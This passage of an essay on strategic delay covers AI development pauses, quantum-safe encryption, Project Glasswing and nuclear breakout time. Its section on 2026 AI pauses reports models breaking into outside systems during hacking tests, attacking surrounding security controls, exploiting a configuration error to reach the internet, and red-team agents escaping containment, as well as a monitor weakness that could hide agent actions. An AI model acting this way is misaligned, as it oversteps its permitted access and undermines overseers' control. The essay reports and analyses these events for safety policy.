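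The pause gave scientists about seven months to agree on precautions, and nearly all of this evidence came from later work done under them. The 1974 letter had asked scientists not to do experiments like the polyoma one, which Rowe and Martin could do only because the pause had ended and they had a maximum-containment laboratory.

James Watson, who signed the letter, later called the moratorium a mistake because the dangers turned out to be imaginary. Nobody knew that in 1974, and a seven-month pause was a small sacrifice to find out. A stronger criticism concerns what the scientists left out. The organisers of Asilomar kept biological weapons and the genetic alteration of people off the agenda. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that scientists were making public policy in private. The historian Susan Wright argued that Falmouth and similar meetings concentrated on epidemics and neglected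 the risk to laboratory workers, while universities and companies pressed for looser rules. The guidelines also applied only to researchers with federal funding.

The most important omission at Asilomar was weapons. In the 1970s the Soviet Union began a secret programme that used genetic engineering to make bacteria resistant to antibiotics. The scientists at Asilomar had used their time well on accidents, which they knew how to study, but laboratory precautions could not stop a government from making dangerous bacteria deliberately.

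### A burst of progress once the system exists

Biologists in 1974 already had the bacteria they were worried about, but nobody has a superintelligence to study. Bostrom thinks this should determine when a pause takes place. Until a superintelligence exists, safety researchers can work on weaker systems and theory, and he expects moderate progress. Once it exists, they can run it under restrictions, see how it fails as they slowly raise its abilities, and use it to help with their research.

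Bostrom expects very rapid progress in the first weeks or months, and fast progress for about another year. As the easier problems run out, he expects progress to return to roughly its earlier rate for several years and then become very slow.

Suppose a system is ready with a launch risk of 20 percent. Researchers cut the risk by 40 percent in the first three months, to 12 percent, then by half over the next year, to 6 percent, and by 10 percent a year after that. Another year would lower the risk by only 0.6 percentage points, less than the background hazard of 1 percent a year, so the developer should launch after fifteen months. If the developer had instead waited fifteen months before the system existed, when research removed 10 percent of the risk a year, the risk would have fallen only to 17.5 percent.

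In most of Bostrom's scenarios, the best pause lasts between a few months and a few years. If the developer can also choose how quickly to reach the finished system, hurrying is often best, because the productive period for safety research then starts sooner. He sums up this combination of fast development and a later pause as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

He also models a developer who does not know the risk and learns about it from tests. Researchers run a new test each time they have cut the risk by another fifth, and the chance of failing equals the remaining risk. Such tests identify very dangerous systems but reveal little about moderately dangerous ones. If the risk stayed constant, a system with an 80 percent risk would pass three tests in a row less than 1 percent of the time, compared with 51 percent for a system with a 20 percent risk and 73 percent for one with a 10 percent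 risk. The developer should still base the launch date on the results, as with Koh and Sanguanmoo's speed limit.

The rates of progress in these scenarios are assumptions. The burst is plausible, since the polyoma experiment also depended on having the real organism, but a few months of work may not solve the last problems. If researchers made no faster progress with the finished system than without it, saving the pause for the end would have no benefit.

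### Early pauses and late ones

Gan tests Bostrom's idea in the 18-month scenario described earlier, in which full-speed development carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. This time the developer pauses for 12 months and moves the computing power it had been using to build stronger AI into safety research. Eleven times as much computing power makes the research only 2.16 times as fast, because of diminishing returns. After the pause, development resumes at its former pace.

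Two things could make it better to wait before pausing. Safety research may become more productive as AI improves, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argues that current models have already made it much more productive than it was a few years ago. Some of what researchers learn from early models may also stop applying to later ones. Gan calculates the best date to start a pause with and without each effect.

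| Research productivity by the end | Early knowledge that still applies at the end | Best month to start | Risk if the pause starts at once | Risk if it starts at the best time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Three times higher | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Unchanged | Half | 2.1 | 31% | 31% |
| Three times higher | Half | 9.2 | 30% | 27% |

Waiting to pause helps noticeably only when both effects are present, and then by about three percentage points. Even when research becomes three times as productive, an early pause remains best if the knowledge lasts, because it protects every later stage. A late pause cannot undo the danger people have already faced. In the first row, a 12-month pause lowers the risk by 60 points if it begins at the start but raises it if it begins in month 17.

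Bostrom's model favors a later pause than Gan's mainly because it assumes that a finished system cannot cause a catastrophe until its developer launches it. In Gan's model, systems are dangerous while developers build and use them, and three quarters of the danger falls in the last three months of the scenario. Which model fits better depends on whether developers can safely keep and study a system that would be unsafe to release.

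The small gain from waiting also depends on Gan's scenario, in which research productivity rises smoothly. If productivity instead jumped when the finished system appeared, as Bostrom expects, a late pause would be more attractive.

### Whether a late pause would happen

A late pause comes when the technology is most dangerous and most valuable, so developers may be least willing to stop. Bostrom expects that if the death rate changes suddenly around that time, it will probably rise. Nearly finished AI systems could help people make biological weapons, or raise the stakes between governments enough to start a war. In the example above, a background hazard of 10 percent a year instead of 1 percent would shorten the best pause from fifteen months to three.

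Rivals can also shorten a pause. Bostrom thinks the most attractive pause is one in which the leading developer uses up its own lead, because it needs no new authority and ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But he describes current leads as a few months. With a four-month lead, the developer in the example could reduce the risk from 20 to about 11 percent before a rival caught up, and with eight months it could reach 9 percent. Even a short lead is useful because the risk falls fastest early in the pause, but the developer can't reach 6 percent unless the rival stops as well.

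Bostrom warns that if people pause too early and learn little, they may decide that pausing is pointless and refuse to do it again when it would help. The pause on gene splicing avoided this problem because it was short and work resumed under rules that the NIH could relax. An AI developer could similarly pause briefly at several stages, although its lead over rivals would limit the total length of the pauses.

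The right moment to pause is also hard to identify. In Gan's scenario, AI covers the upper half of its range of ability in the last three months. A company that planned to stop near the end could easily stop too late, and it could lose much more by waiting than it could gain. This favors pausing somewhat early unless developers have good evidence that research on later systems is far more productive.

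### What the AI pauses of 2026 produced

Some companies stopped parts of their work in 2026, mostly after something had gone wrong. An early case resembles Bostrom's burst. In July, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reported that staff using a model trained for long tasks had seen new kinds of failure that the company's tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access to the model and used the failures to build new tests, which it could not have done without a system that failed in those ways.

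The same month, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking skill broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then stopped running its most advanced models on its research computers wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored some of this work fairly quickly under tighter controls. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for success) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August.

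OpenAI used the time mostly for security. It isolated programs that run code written by AI, cut riskier work off from the internet and removed shared services that an agent might exploit. It had concentrated its monitoring on the runs it considered most dangerous, but now required it for all reinforcement learning and testing with tools on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every step and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes.

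The monitoring uses about a fifth as much computing power as the activity it monitors, so OpenAI will keep paying for it long after the pause. Experts told Fortune that the computing used to investigate the break-in probably cost between $4 million and $15 million (*OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, 2026).

Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that the company's new model, Astra, refused 91.5 percent of disallowed requests for hacking help in tests that used tricks to get around its restrictions, compared with 59 percent for Sol. In another set of tests, researchers gave each model very hard hacking tasks and a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead. Sol attempted such an attack in 56 percent of these tests, and Astra never did.

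These figures do not measure what two weeks of safety work achieved. OpenAI credits Astra's better behavior to several long-running projects, and it compared two different models, not the same model before and after the pause. It also used its own tests. The clearest results of the pause were the new security controls, which soon failed in at least one place.

On 20 September, about three weeks after the large run restarted, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and using them internally. It then had teams of AI agents try to break out of the company's restricted environments. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents escaped, moved between systems and reached the internet by exploiting previously unknown flaws in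 open-source software and mistakes in OpenAI's own services. OpenAI says it found no route that agents could easily use while hiding from its monitors.

OpenAI repaired the flaws and restarted training on 1 October, after an 11-day pause. One flaw was in Brotli, a data-compression tool that many websites use. Brotli's developers had corrected the cause in February without knowing that it was a security problem, but they did not release a new version until OpenAI told them. People outside the company therefore also benefited from the pause.

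The speed of this work gives some support to Bostrom's idea that a capable system can help make itself safer. In 11 days, AI agents found weaknesses that OpenAI's engineers had missed during the August repairs. But AI agents may not be as fast at working out whether a model's aims are acceptable, because that task lacks the clear sign of success that comes with finding a way out of a computer system.

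Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that in mid-August Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, at first said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. But on 31 August, Anthropic said it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. In July it had disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests.

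In late September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, because in internal tests the model did not reliably stay within the limits its users had set. Bostrom recommends pausing at this point, after a system is capable but before it is released. The case is also a reason to take Gan's idea of fading knowledge seriously, since OpenAI had described the previous Astra as its best model at respecting such limits.

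Gina Neff, who directs a technology and democracy centre at Cambridge, called the August announcement "the case for safety by press release", as tbreak reported, and asked whether voluntary safeguards work without government oversight. Later disclosures only partly answer her question. In October two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, reported weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems during a trial review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the groups it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that neither group had verified the fixes. By then OpenAI had been training its most advanced models again for three weeks, with the models' internet access blocked.

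## Time to build defences against an attack known to be coming

People must design a defence and then put it into wide use, and attackers may get the harmful capability before that work is finished. The repaired version of Brotli, for example, protects a website only after somebody installs it.

How much a delay helps depends on how far the defenders have got. Let L be the defensive lead time, the time between learning that a harmful capability is coming and its being available to attackers. Let D be the time needed to design a defence, and I the time needed to install it everywhere at a steady rate. When the attackers are ready, the share of people who have the defence is

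(L − D) / I

The share is zero if L is shorter than D, and 100 percent once L reaches D + I. With 12 months of warning, 6 months of design and 24 months of installation, a quarter of people have the defence in time. A three-month delay raises that to 37.5 percent. If the design takes 15 months, the same delay protects nobody, because the designers finish on the day the attackers are ready. Further delay adds no protection once everyone has the defence.

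### Replacing encryption before quantum computers can break it

Much of the world's encryption relies on mathematical problems that ordinary computers cannot solve in any useful time. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large quantum computer, a machine that uses the physics of very small particles to speed up certain calculations, could solve these problems. Nobody has yet built one large enough, and replacement encryption methods are already available. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets American encryption standards, published them in August 2024, but their installation is far behind.

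The mathematician Michele Mosca reduced the problem to an inequality. Let x be the number of years that data must stay secret, y the number of years that people need to change their encryption, and z the number of years until a quantum computer can break the old methods. There is trouble if

x + y > z

Suppose a hospital must keep records secret for 20 years and needs nine years to change its encryption. A record it sends just before finishing must stay secret until 29 years from now. If the quantum computer arrives in 15 years, anyone who copied the record can read it 14 years too early.

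The excess, x + y − z, is also the number of years of the hospital's messages that are at risk. A record is exposed if its 20 years end after the machine arrives. This is true of everything sent from five years ago until the hospital finishes the change nine years from now, a total of 14 years of messages. Attackers can store the five years' worth already sent and wait for the machine, a practice known as "harvest now, decrypt later".

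Finishing the switch to new encryption a year earlier and delaying the quantum computer by a year both reduce the exposure by one year of messages. But new encryption cannot protect a message that someone has already copied. Even if the hospital finished today, the five years of old records would remain exposed, and only delaying the quantum computer would reduce that exposure.

The table shows the earliest date at which a quantum computer could arrive without exposing any secrets.

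| Old encryption ends | Secret for 5 years | Secret for 10 years | Secret for 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2030 | End of 2035 | End of 2040 | End of 2055 |
| End of 2035 | End of 2040 | End of 2045 | End of 2060 |
| End of 2044 | End of 2049 | End of 2054 | End of 2069 |

The first two rows match American deadlines. In June 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to protect their most sensitive systems with new methods for agreeing on secret keys by the end of 2030, and with new digital signatures by the end of 2031. According to The Hacker News (2026), this brought the earlier 2035 target forward by four to five years. Signatures can wait a little longer because a forger can do nothing until he has the machine, and storing messages now doesn't help him.

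NIST's October 2026 roadmap covers the rest. According to Help Net Security's *NIST starts the countdown to retire quantum-vulnerable encryption* (2026), it discourages quantum-vulnerable methods after 2030 and forbids them under NIST standards after 2035. NIST notes that earlier encryption changes took 10 to 20 years. Counting 20 years from the 2024 standards gives the last row of the table.

Other governments have set similar dates. GSMA's *Post Quantum Government Initiatives by Country and Region* lists 2030 for Australia, and 2031 and 2035 for Canada. The consultant Ivezic (2026) finds in *PQC Migration Timeline Now Tracks 162 Milestones* that regulators keep moving their dates forward.

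Estimates of how large a quantum computer must be to break common encryption are falling. In 2019, researchers thought that breaking one common form would take about 20 million qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer. *How seriously is your business taking the 'Q-Day' threat* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) reports two estimates from March 2026, one of under 500,000 qubits and one of about 10,000. It also says that Google has brought its own deadline for switching to new encryption forward to 2029. The estimates concern different machines and kinds of encryption, and none includes a date. But the time left before such a machine exists now looks shorter than it did, and many businesses have not started replacing their encryption.

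In *Quantum computing's uncertain timetable*, Tim Hudson argues that organisations should ask how long they would need to change instead of when the machine will arrive. Hudson is president of the OpenSSL Corporation, which supports widely used encryption software. His advice is sensible because an organisation can estimate y by listing where it uses encryption, and the list is useful whatever z turns out to be. For information that must stay secret for 25 years, the table suggests it is probably too late to avoid all exposure, so the organisation should change the systems that protect it first.

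### The adaptation buffer

Shor's warning gave defenders more than 30 years to prepare. With AI, the first clear sign of a dangerous ability may be a model that already has it. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner calls the time between the first demonstration of an ability and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer".

The buffer ends because reproducing a given level of ability gets cheaper. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that training OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in computing in 2020. Two years later, another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that.

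Toner therefore separates rules for the most advanced systems, which only a few companies can afford to build, from rules meant to keep a given ability out of reach permanently. She compares permanent restrictions to controlling nuclear weapons in a world where a bomb needs less and less uranium, until officials have to watch anyone with enough soil. She prefers to restrict a new ability for a limited time and use that time to prepare. Companies can extend that time by keeping new models private for longer, and better forecasts let defenders start preparing earlier.

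Bernardi and colleagues describe a chain of five steps that helps sort the preparations: a developer builds an ability, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, initial harm follows, and that harm leads to wider damage. A delay acts on the first two steps, while adaptation acts on the other three, taking as given which abilities exist and who has them. Adaptation can make dangerous use harder, stop an attempt from succeeding, or limit the damage when one succeeds.

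Three kinds of measure could reduce the harm from an AI-assisted attack on a power grid. Agreements to prosecute hackers across borders may deter some attackers, shared warnings and better security software may stop others, and spare equipment and repair plans shorten the blackout. If each kind independently halved the expected loss, an eighth would remain. Repair plans are also useful if the buffer turns out to be shorter than expected, because they do not depend on stopping the attack.

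The length of the buffer depends partly on how far open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify, lag behind the best models. Developers cannot withdraw these models after release or monitor their use, and users can often remove their safeguards cheaply. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in 2026 that open-weight models were about four months behind.

In July 2026, the British government's AI Security Institute measured how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones in hacking alone. In its paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

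AISI tested the models on 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw, and on attacks against whole simulated networks. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched models released four months earlier. In a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a model almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse on that attack than a model seven months older that was not among the best at hacking even when it was released, so its lag on long attacks is greater than the headline range suggests. No one defended the simulated networks, and AISI warns that the results do not predict how soon open-weight models will match the large jump in hacking ability that closed models made in April 2026.

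### What Project Glasswing found and fixed

One of the models behind that jump was Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. On 7 April, Anthropic announced that it would not release the model to the public because the model was too good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Instead, through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave about 50 organisations access so that they could repair their software first. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, the programmer Willison (2026) agreed that the industry needed time to prepare.

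According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the partner companies found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their software in the first weeks. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model. Outsiders cannot count all the repairs the partners made to their own products.

Outsiders can follow the open-source part better. Anthropic used Mythos Preview and other Claude models to scan freely available software that much of the internet relies on, and it publishes running totals of reports and patches. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) gives the early figures, and Anthropic (2026) gives the later ones.

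| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to have a patch | 97 | 629 |
| Patched share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

In those 164 days, maintainers (the people who look after each piece of software) received about 650 reports a month and patched about 100 flaws. At that rate of patching, they would need nearly four years to fix the flaws already reported. They will not need to patch all of them, since some reports are duplicates or false alarms and others describe flaws that hardly matter. Even so, clearing the backlog would take far longer than any estimate of the buffer.

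In May, Anthropic wrote that a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average. That average is probably too low, because it was taken a few weeks into the project and could include only flaws that maintainers fixed quickly.

The delays begin before maintainers receive a report. By November outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of the suspected flaws and confirmed 6,009, but maintainers had received only 1,862 reports through this process. Anthropic said it lacked the capacity to report every confirmed flaw. It sent another 3,225 reports directly, without outside review, in some cases because maintainers asked for them.

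*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security company VulnCheck, counts 217 fixes. Only 15 of those came after early September, while Anthropic added nearly 12,000 suspected flaws over the same period. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) explains that 217 is the number marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public list, while 629 includes every patch Anthropic knows of, whether or not the maintainer replied. It also notes that VulnCheck sells data on software flaws and advertises its products at the end of the article. The 629 figure is the better measure of how many flaws have a patch, but it doesn't show how many users have installed one.

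VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 officially catalogued flaws it could trace to Anthropic. This could be because most of the flaws were not very useful to attackers, or because defenders fixed them first. Many of the reports described minor problems. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had decided that 19 of 34 published reports did not describe security flaws, rated six as low severity and had nine still to assess.

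Other companies quickly caught up with Mythos Preview. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete one of AISI's simulated attacks from start to finish. AISI dates both models' jumps in capability to April. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months and might release them without adequate safeguards.

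For defenders, the more important date is when attackers can use such a model freely. The Decoder reported that AISI and its American counterpart tested Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and found it the best open-weight model yet at hacking, but far behind the leading American models. Its safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks. Defenders therefore still had time to prepare for the hardest attacks after the first rival model arrived, but attackers could already use an open-weight model for easier ones.

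In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier disputes that Mythos Preview was better than other models at finding flaws. If he is right, withholding it delayed attackers less than Anthropic claimed, since they could find many of the same flaws with models already on sale. Anthropic accepts that public models can find large numbers of flaws, but says they are worse at finding the most sophisticated ones and at turning flaws into working attacks. The AISI tests support Anthropic on the ability to turn flaws into working attacks, which matters most for judging the delay.

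### Deadlines for publishing software flaws

Security researchers have long used a short delay of this kind. Someone who finds a flaw usually tells the software's maker privately and publishes it 90 days later, or about 45 days after a patch if the maker releases one sooner. The wait protects users while they update, and the fixed date stops the maker from putting off the repair indefinitely.

Evidence from before the AI tools suggests that people use a delay better when they know when it will end. Ashish Arora and colleagues found in a 2010 study that publishing a flaw made the software's maker nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in many companies' products and enforces a 90-day deadline for fixing them, reported that makers took 52 days on average to fix the flaws it found in 2021, compared with about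 80 days three years earlier. Only one flaw that year missed both the deadline and its short grace period. Makers may also have been getting faster for other reasons.

The deadline had less effect on Anthropic's open-source reports. In May, Anthropic explained the small number of patches partly by saying that the 90 days had only just begun. For the 1,596 flaws reported by 22 May, the 90 days ended by 20 August. Even if all 629 patches known in November were for these flaws, they would cover only 39 percent. Some of the rest did not need a patch, and Anthropic may have missed patches for others, but these reasons probably don't explain the whole gap. A deadline can make a company move staff from new features to repairs, but it doesn't give volunteers more time, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

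Slower reporting is also risky, because others may find the same flaws. VulnCheck had warned that findings left waiting would be duplicated, and it reported that the number of duplicates on Anthropic's list rose from two in early September to 1,670 in early November. A change in record-keeping may explain part of the jump. But Linus Torvalds, the founder of Linux, also complained in May that researchers with the same AI tools were reporting the same flaws, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era*. If honest researchers keep finding the same flaws, attackers with similar tools can find them too.

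### Viruses and defences that work in advance

Finding a software flaw early usually helps defenders, because they can often repair it in weeks. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues in *Delay, Detect, Defend* (2022) that finding a dangerous virus early may help attackers instead. Once scientists show that a virus could cause a pandemic and publish its genome, many people with laboratory training could make it, while a vaccine would take far longer to develop and distribute. He estimated that within a decade tens of thousands of people could each get the information needed to start a pandemic alone.

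Esvelt therefore wants governments to ban experiments that identify viruses capable of causing pandemics, and he wants DNA synthesis companies to check what their customers are ordering. To detect an attack, he proposes routinely sequencing all the genetic material in environmental samples and looking for anything that is spreading exponentially. His main defences are reliable protective equipment for essential workers and overhead lamps whose short-wavelength ultraviolet light kills airborne microbes but appears harmless to people.

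Early discovery of a virus would let vaccine makers start sooner, as supporters of virus research argue, but researchers can't easily show that a vaccine works against a virus that is not yet infecting people. Masks and lamps avoid this problem because they work against many viruses, so nobody needs to know which one is coming. Governments could start supplying masks and installing lamps now, and every year of delay in the spread of dangerous knowledge would give them time to protect more buildings and workers.

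Some software defences are similarly general. Anthropic recommends requiring more than a password to log in, using safer default settings and keeping detailed records of activity. These measures limit the damage from flaws that nobody has found yet.

### Short buffers and unequal access

A buffer of four to seven months is too short for many defences. It may be long enough for a well-staffed software team to patch a known flaw, but changing the world's encryption takes 10 to 20 years, and electricity companies may need years to replace old control systems. Toner accepts this objection. She is pessimistic about society's chances if AI moves so fast that several threats arrive together, and adds that a new technique could suddenly make models that are already public much better at hacking. That would leave hardly any buffer.

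She replies that adapting is still a better plan than trying to restrict access forever. That is convincing for abilities that soon become cheap, but it doesn't settle how long a temporary restriction should last. If defenders need two years to protect hospitals and the buffer is six months, they need another 18 months of delay or must start 18 months before the first demonstration. A single company can provide little of that delay before rivals catch up.

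Another objection is that restricted access favours large firms. When the project began, Anthropic (2026) named partners such as Amazon, Apple, Google, JPMorganChase and Microsoft, some of which compete with companies that had no access. In June it added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries, including power, water and healthcare providers. It acknowledged that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need such tools. From October, it offered security professionals three levels of access.

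Starting with large suppliers makes sense because one repair can protect all their customers. For most of the June partners, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, an encryption library on billions of devices, that would have let attackers create convincing fake websites for banks. The maintainers' patch can protect people who have never heard of wolfSSL, if the makers of their devices pass it on.

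But software that a small company writes for itself gets no such benefit, and its staff may be slow to install other people's patches. The company that built the model also decides who gets protection first, and it has a commercial interest in the choice. A public body could choose partners by published criteria, such as how many people depend on their software, though setting up that body would use some of the buffer.

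Most small open-source projects are also short of maintainers, not access to the model. Tom's Hardware's *Modern software is built on the backs of low-paid maintainers* describes a list of 23 critical projects, 11 of which have only one or two maintainers. OpenSSL's security inbox went from about nine messages a month to roughly 70. By contrast, companies using another Anthropic tool on their own code patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, more than three times as many as open-source maintainers are known to have patched in seven months of Glasswing.

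In July the American government launched Gold Eagle, a programme to collect reports of flaws and speed up repairs, and at least five industry groups have formed with similar aims. If these efforts doubled the rate of open-source patching for six months, maintainers would fix about 600 more flaws. At the old rate, fixing those extra flaws would take another six months of delay, during which small companies would still lack access to the model.

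## Breakout time: delay that leaves room to detect and respond

Breakout time is how long a state would need, once it decided to build a nuclear weapon, to produce enough weapons-grade uranium or plutonium for one. This is the warning other governments would get. Software maintainers can use extra time to repair their programs, but no comparable repair protects a city from a nuclear weapon, so governments need the time mainly to stop the state before it has one.

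A longer breakout time gives other governments more time to act between a country's decision to build a bomb and its completion. It does not postpone the decision itself. If the country's leaders never decide to build a bomb, nobody uses the extra time, but its existence may be one reason they don't.

### The warning that the 1946 report asked for

In January 1946 the American Secretary of State appointed a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, to study how countries could control atomic energy. Five consultants, chaired by David Lilienthal and including the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, did most of the work. Their study, *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), became known as the Acheson–Lilienthal report. One of its requirements for any adequate plan was that "danger signals must flash early enough" for other nations to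 act, alone or together.

The consultants first considered a treaty that would ban atomic bombs but let each country run its own nuclear industry under inspection, and concluded that it would not work. The same mines, reactors and enrichment plants can serve power stations or bombs, so inspectors would have to work out what the operators intended. By one estimate, a single enrichment plant would need 300 inspectors.

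The Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed that an international authority own the world's uranium and run all the dangerous plants. A government that opened its own uranium mine would then be breaking the rules, whatever it planned to do with the ore. Other countries would be warned at the first step towards a bomb rather than the last.

A government might still seize the international plants on its territory. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, in a chapter reproduced by Atomic Archive, estimated that it would then need a year or more to make enough weapons to influence a war. The estimate was two or three years for a government that took the fuel from a power reactor running on "denatured" uranium or plutonium, which is mixed with another isotope (a variant of the same element) that makes it hard to use in a bomb.

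In a State Department press release of April 1946, twelve scientists from the wartime bomb project, including Oppenheimer, qualified this. They estimated that building a plant to remove the unwanted isotope and processing enough material for a significant number of bombs would probably take one to three years, but that a government that already had a secret plant might need only months. They thought it unwise to count on even a year's warning from denaturing without reasonable assurance that no such plants existed. Critics made much the same objection to the Iran deal almost 70 years later.

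The consultants did not expect to keep the bomb in American hands. They thought the situation would change profoundly within five to twenty years. Sharing knowledge with an international authority would somewhat speed up the end of the American monopoly, they thought, but it would give every country warning of a surprise attack. The United States presented an amended version of their plan to the United Nations, the Soviet Union rejected it, and in 1949 the Soviet Union tested its own bomb.

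### How long is long enough

For the warning to be useful, it has to cover everything that other governments must do before the material is ready:

breakout time > time to detect + time to decide + time to respond

Suppose inspectors need a month to detect and confirm a breakout, and governments need two months to agree on a response. If air strikes then take a month to prepare and carry out, they require a breakout time of more than four months. Sanctions that take eight months to have an effect require more than eleven. In this example, a breakout time of ten months is no more useful than one of five, because it allows the same response.

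Nobody knows in advance how long the three steps will take, so each added month of breakout time slightly improves the odds that it will be long enough. If the steps were equally likely to take any length of time from 2 to 14 months, a breakout time of two and a half months would be long enough in only 4 percent of cases, and one of 12 months in 83 percent.

Under this condition, detecting a breakout a month sooner helps as much as lengthening the breakout time by a month. Inspections and limits on equipment can therefore partly replace each other, but no breakout time is long enough if inspectors never notice the breakout.

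### Calculating the work in a bomb's worth of uranium

Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, while weapons-grade uranium contains about 90 percent. Centrifuges spin uranium gas to produce one stream slightly richer in uranium-235 and another poorer in it. Operators repeat the process in groups of connected machines called cascades. The waste at the end, called tails, still contains a little uranium-235.

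Engineers measure the effort in separative work units, or SWU. Notes from MIT explain that the energy and the capital needed to enrich uranium are both proportional to this quantity, which makes it a good measure of the whole task. According to FAS's *Separation Theory*, the physicist Paul Dirac worked out the underlying idea in 1941. He gave each kilogram of a mixture a value that depends only on x, the share of uranium-235 in it:

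V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln(x / (1 − x))

The value is zero for an even mixture and rises as the mixture gets closer to either pure isotope. The work of enrichment is the value of what comes out minus the value of what goes in:

SWU = P × V(product) + W × V(tails) − F × V(feed)

Because no uranium-235 is lost, making a mass P of product requires a feed mass of P × (product share − tails share) / (feed share − tails share).

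The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check nuclear material, counts 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium as enough for a bomb. To make that much at 90 percent enrichment, a country needs 5,456 kilograms of natural uranium and ends up with 5,431 kilograms of waste, if the waste is 0.3 percent uranium-235. This takes about 4,820 separative work units (SWU), calculated using value-function figures of 1.758 for the product, 5.771 for the waste and 4.869 for the natural uranium.

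The 2015 deal allowed Iran to enrich uranium with 5,060 IR-1 centrifuges, its oldest type. Brookings' *Iranian breakout timelines in a comprehensive deal* assumes that each does about one separative work unit (SWU) a year, so breakout would take 11.4 months. At 0.9 SWU each, it would take 12.7 months.

Breakout time is much shorter if the country starts with uranium it has already enriched. The table uses the same 5,060 machines, the same 25 kilograms of product and the same tails.

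| Starting material | Uranium needed | Work remaining | Work already done | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural, 0.7% | 5,456 kg | 4,820 SWU | 0% | 11.4 months |
| Enriched to 3.67% | 665 kg | 1,730 SWU | 64% | 4.1 months |
| Enriched to 20% | 114 kg | 460 SWU | 90% | 33 days |
| Enriched to 60% | 38 kg | 110 SWU | 98% | 8 days |

Enriching uranium to 3.67 percent for reactor fuel takes nearly two thirds of the work needed to reach 90 percent. Most of the effort goes into the early stages, when the machines have to process tonnes of material to remove the unwanted isotope. By the time the uranium reaches 60 percent, only a few dozen kilograms remain.

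A stock of highly enriched uranium can matter far more than the number of centrifuges. Starting with 38 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, 500 IR-1 centrifuges could produce enough material for a bomb in 83 days. To match that with natural uranium, a country would need over 21,000 IR-1s, more than Iran had installed when it negotiated the deal.

A country with a large stock of enriched uranium can also break out faster by using more of it. In a simplified model, Strategic Simplicity's *Coming Up Short* assumes that Iran would leave tails of 1.5 percent when it started from uranium enriched to 3.67 percent. Iran would then use about 1,000 kilograms of feed instead of 665, but would need only about 1,000 SWU, which the same 5,060 centrifuges could supply in 2.4 months.

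### What the 2015 deal changed

Iran had been developing uranium enrichment under international suspicion since the early 2000s. In 2015 it agreed to the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in exchange for relief from sanctions.

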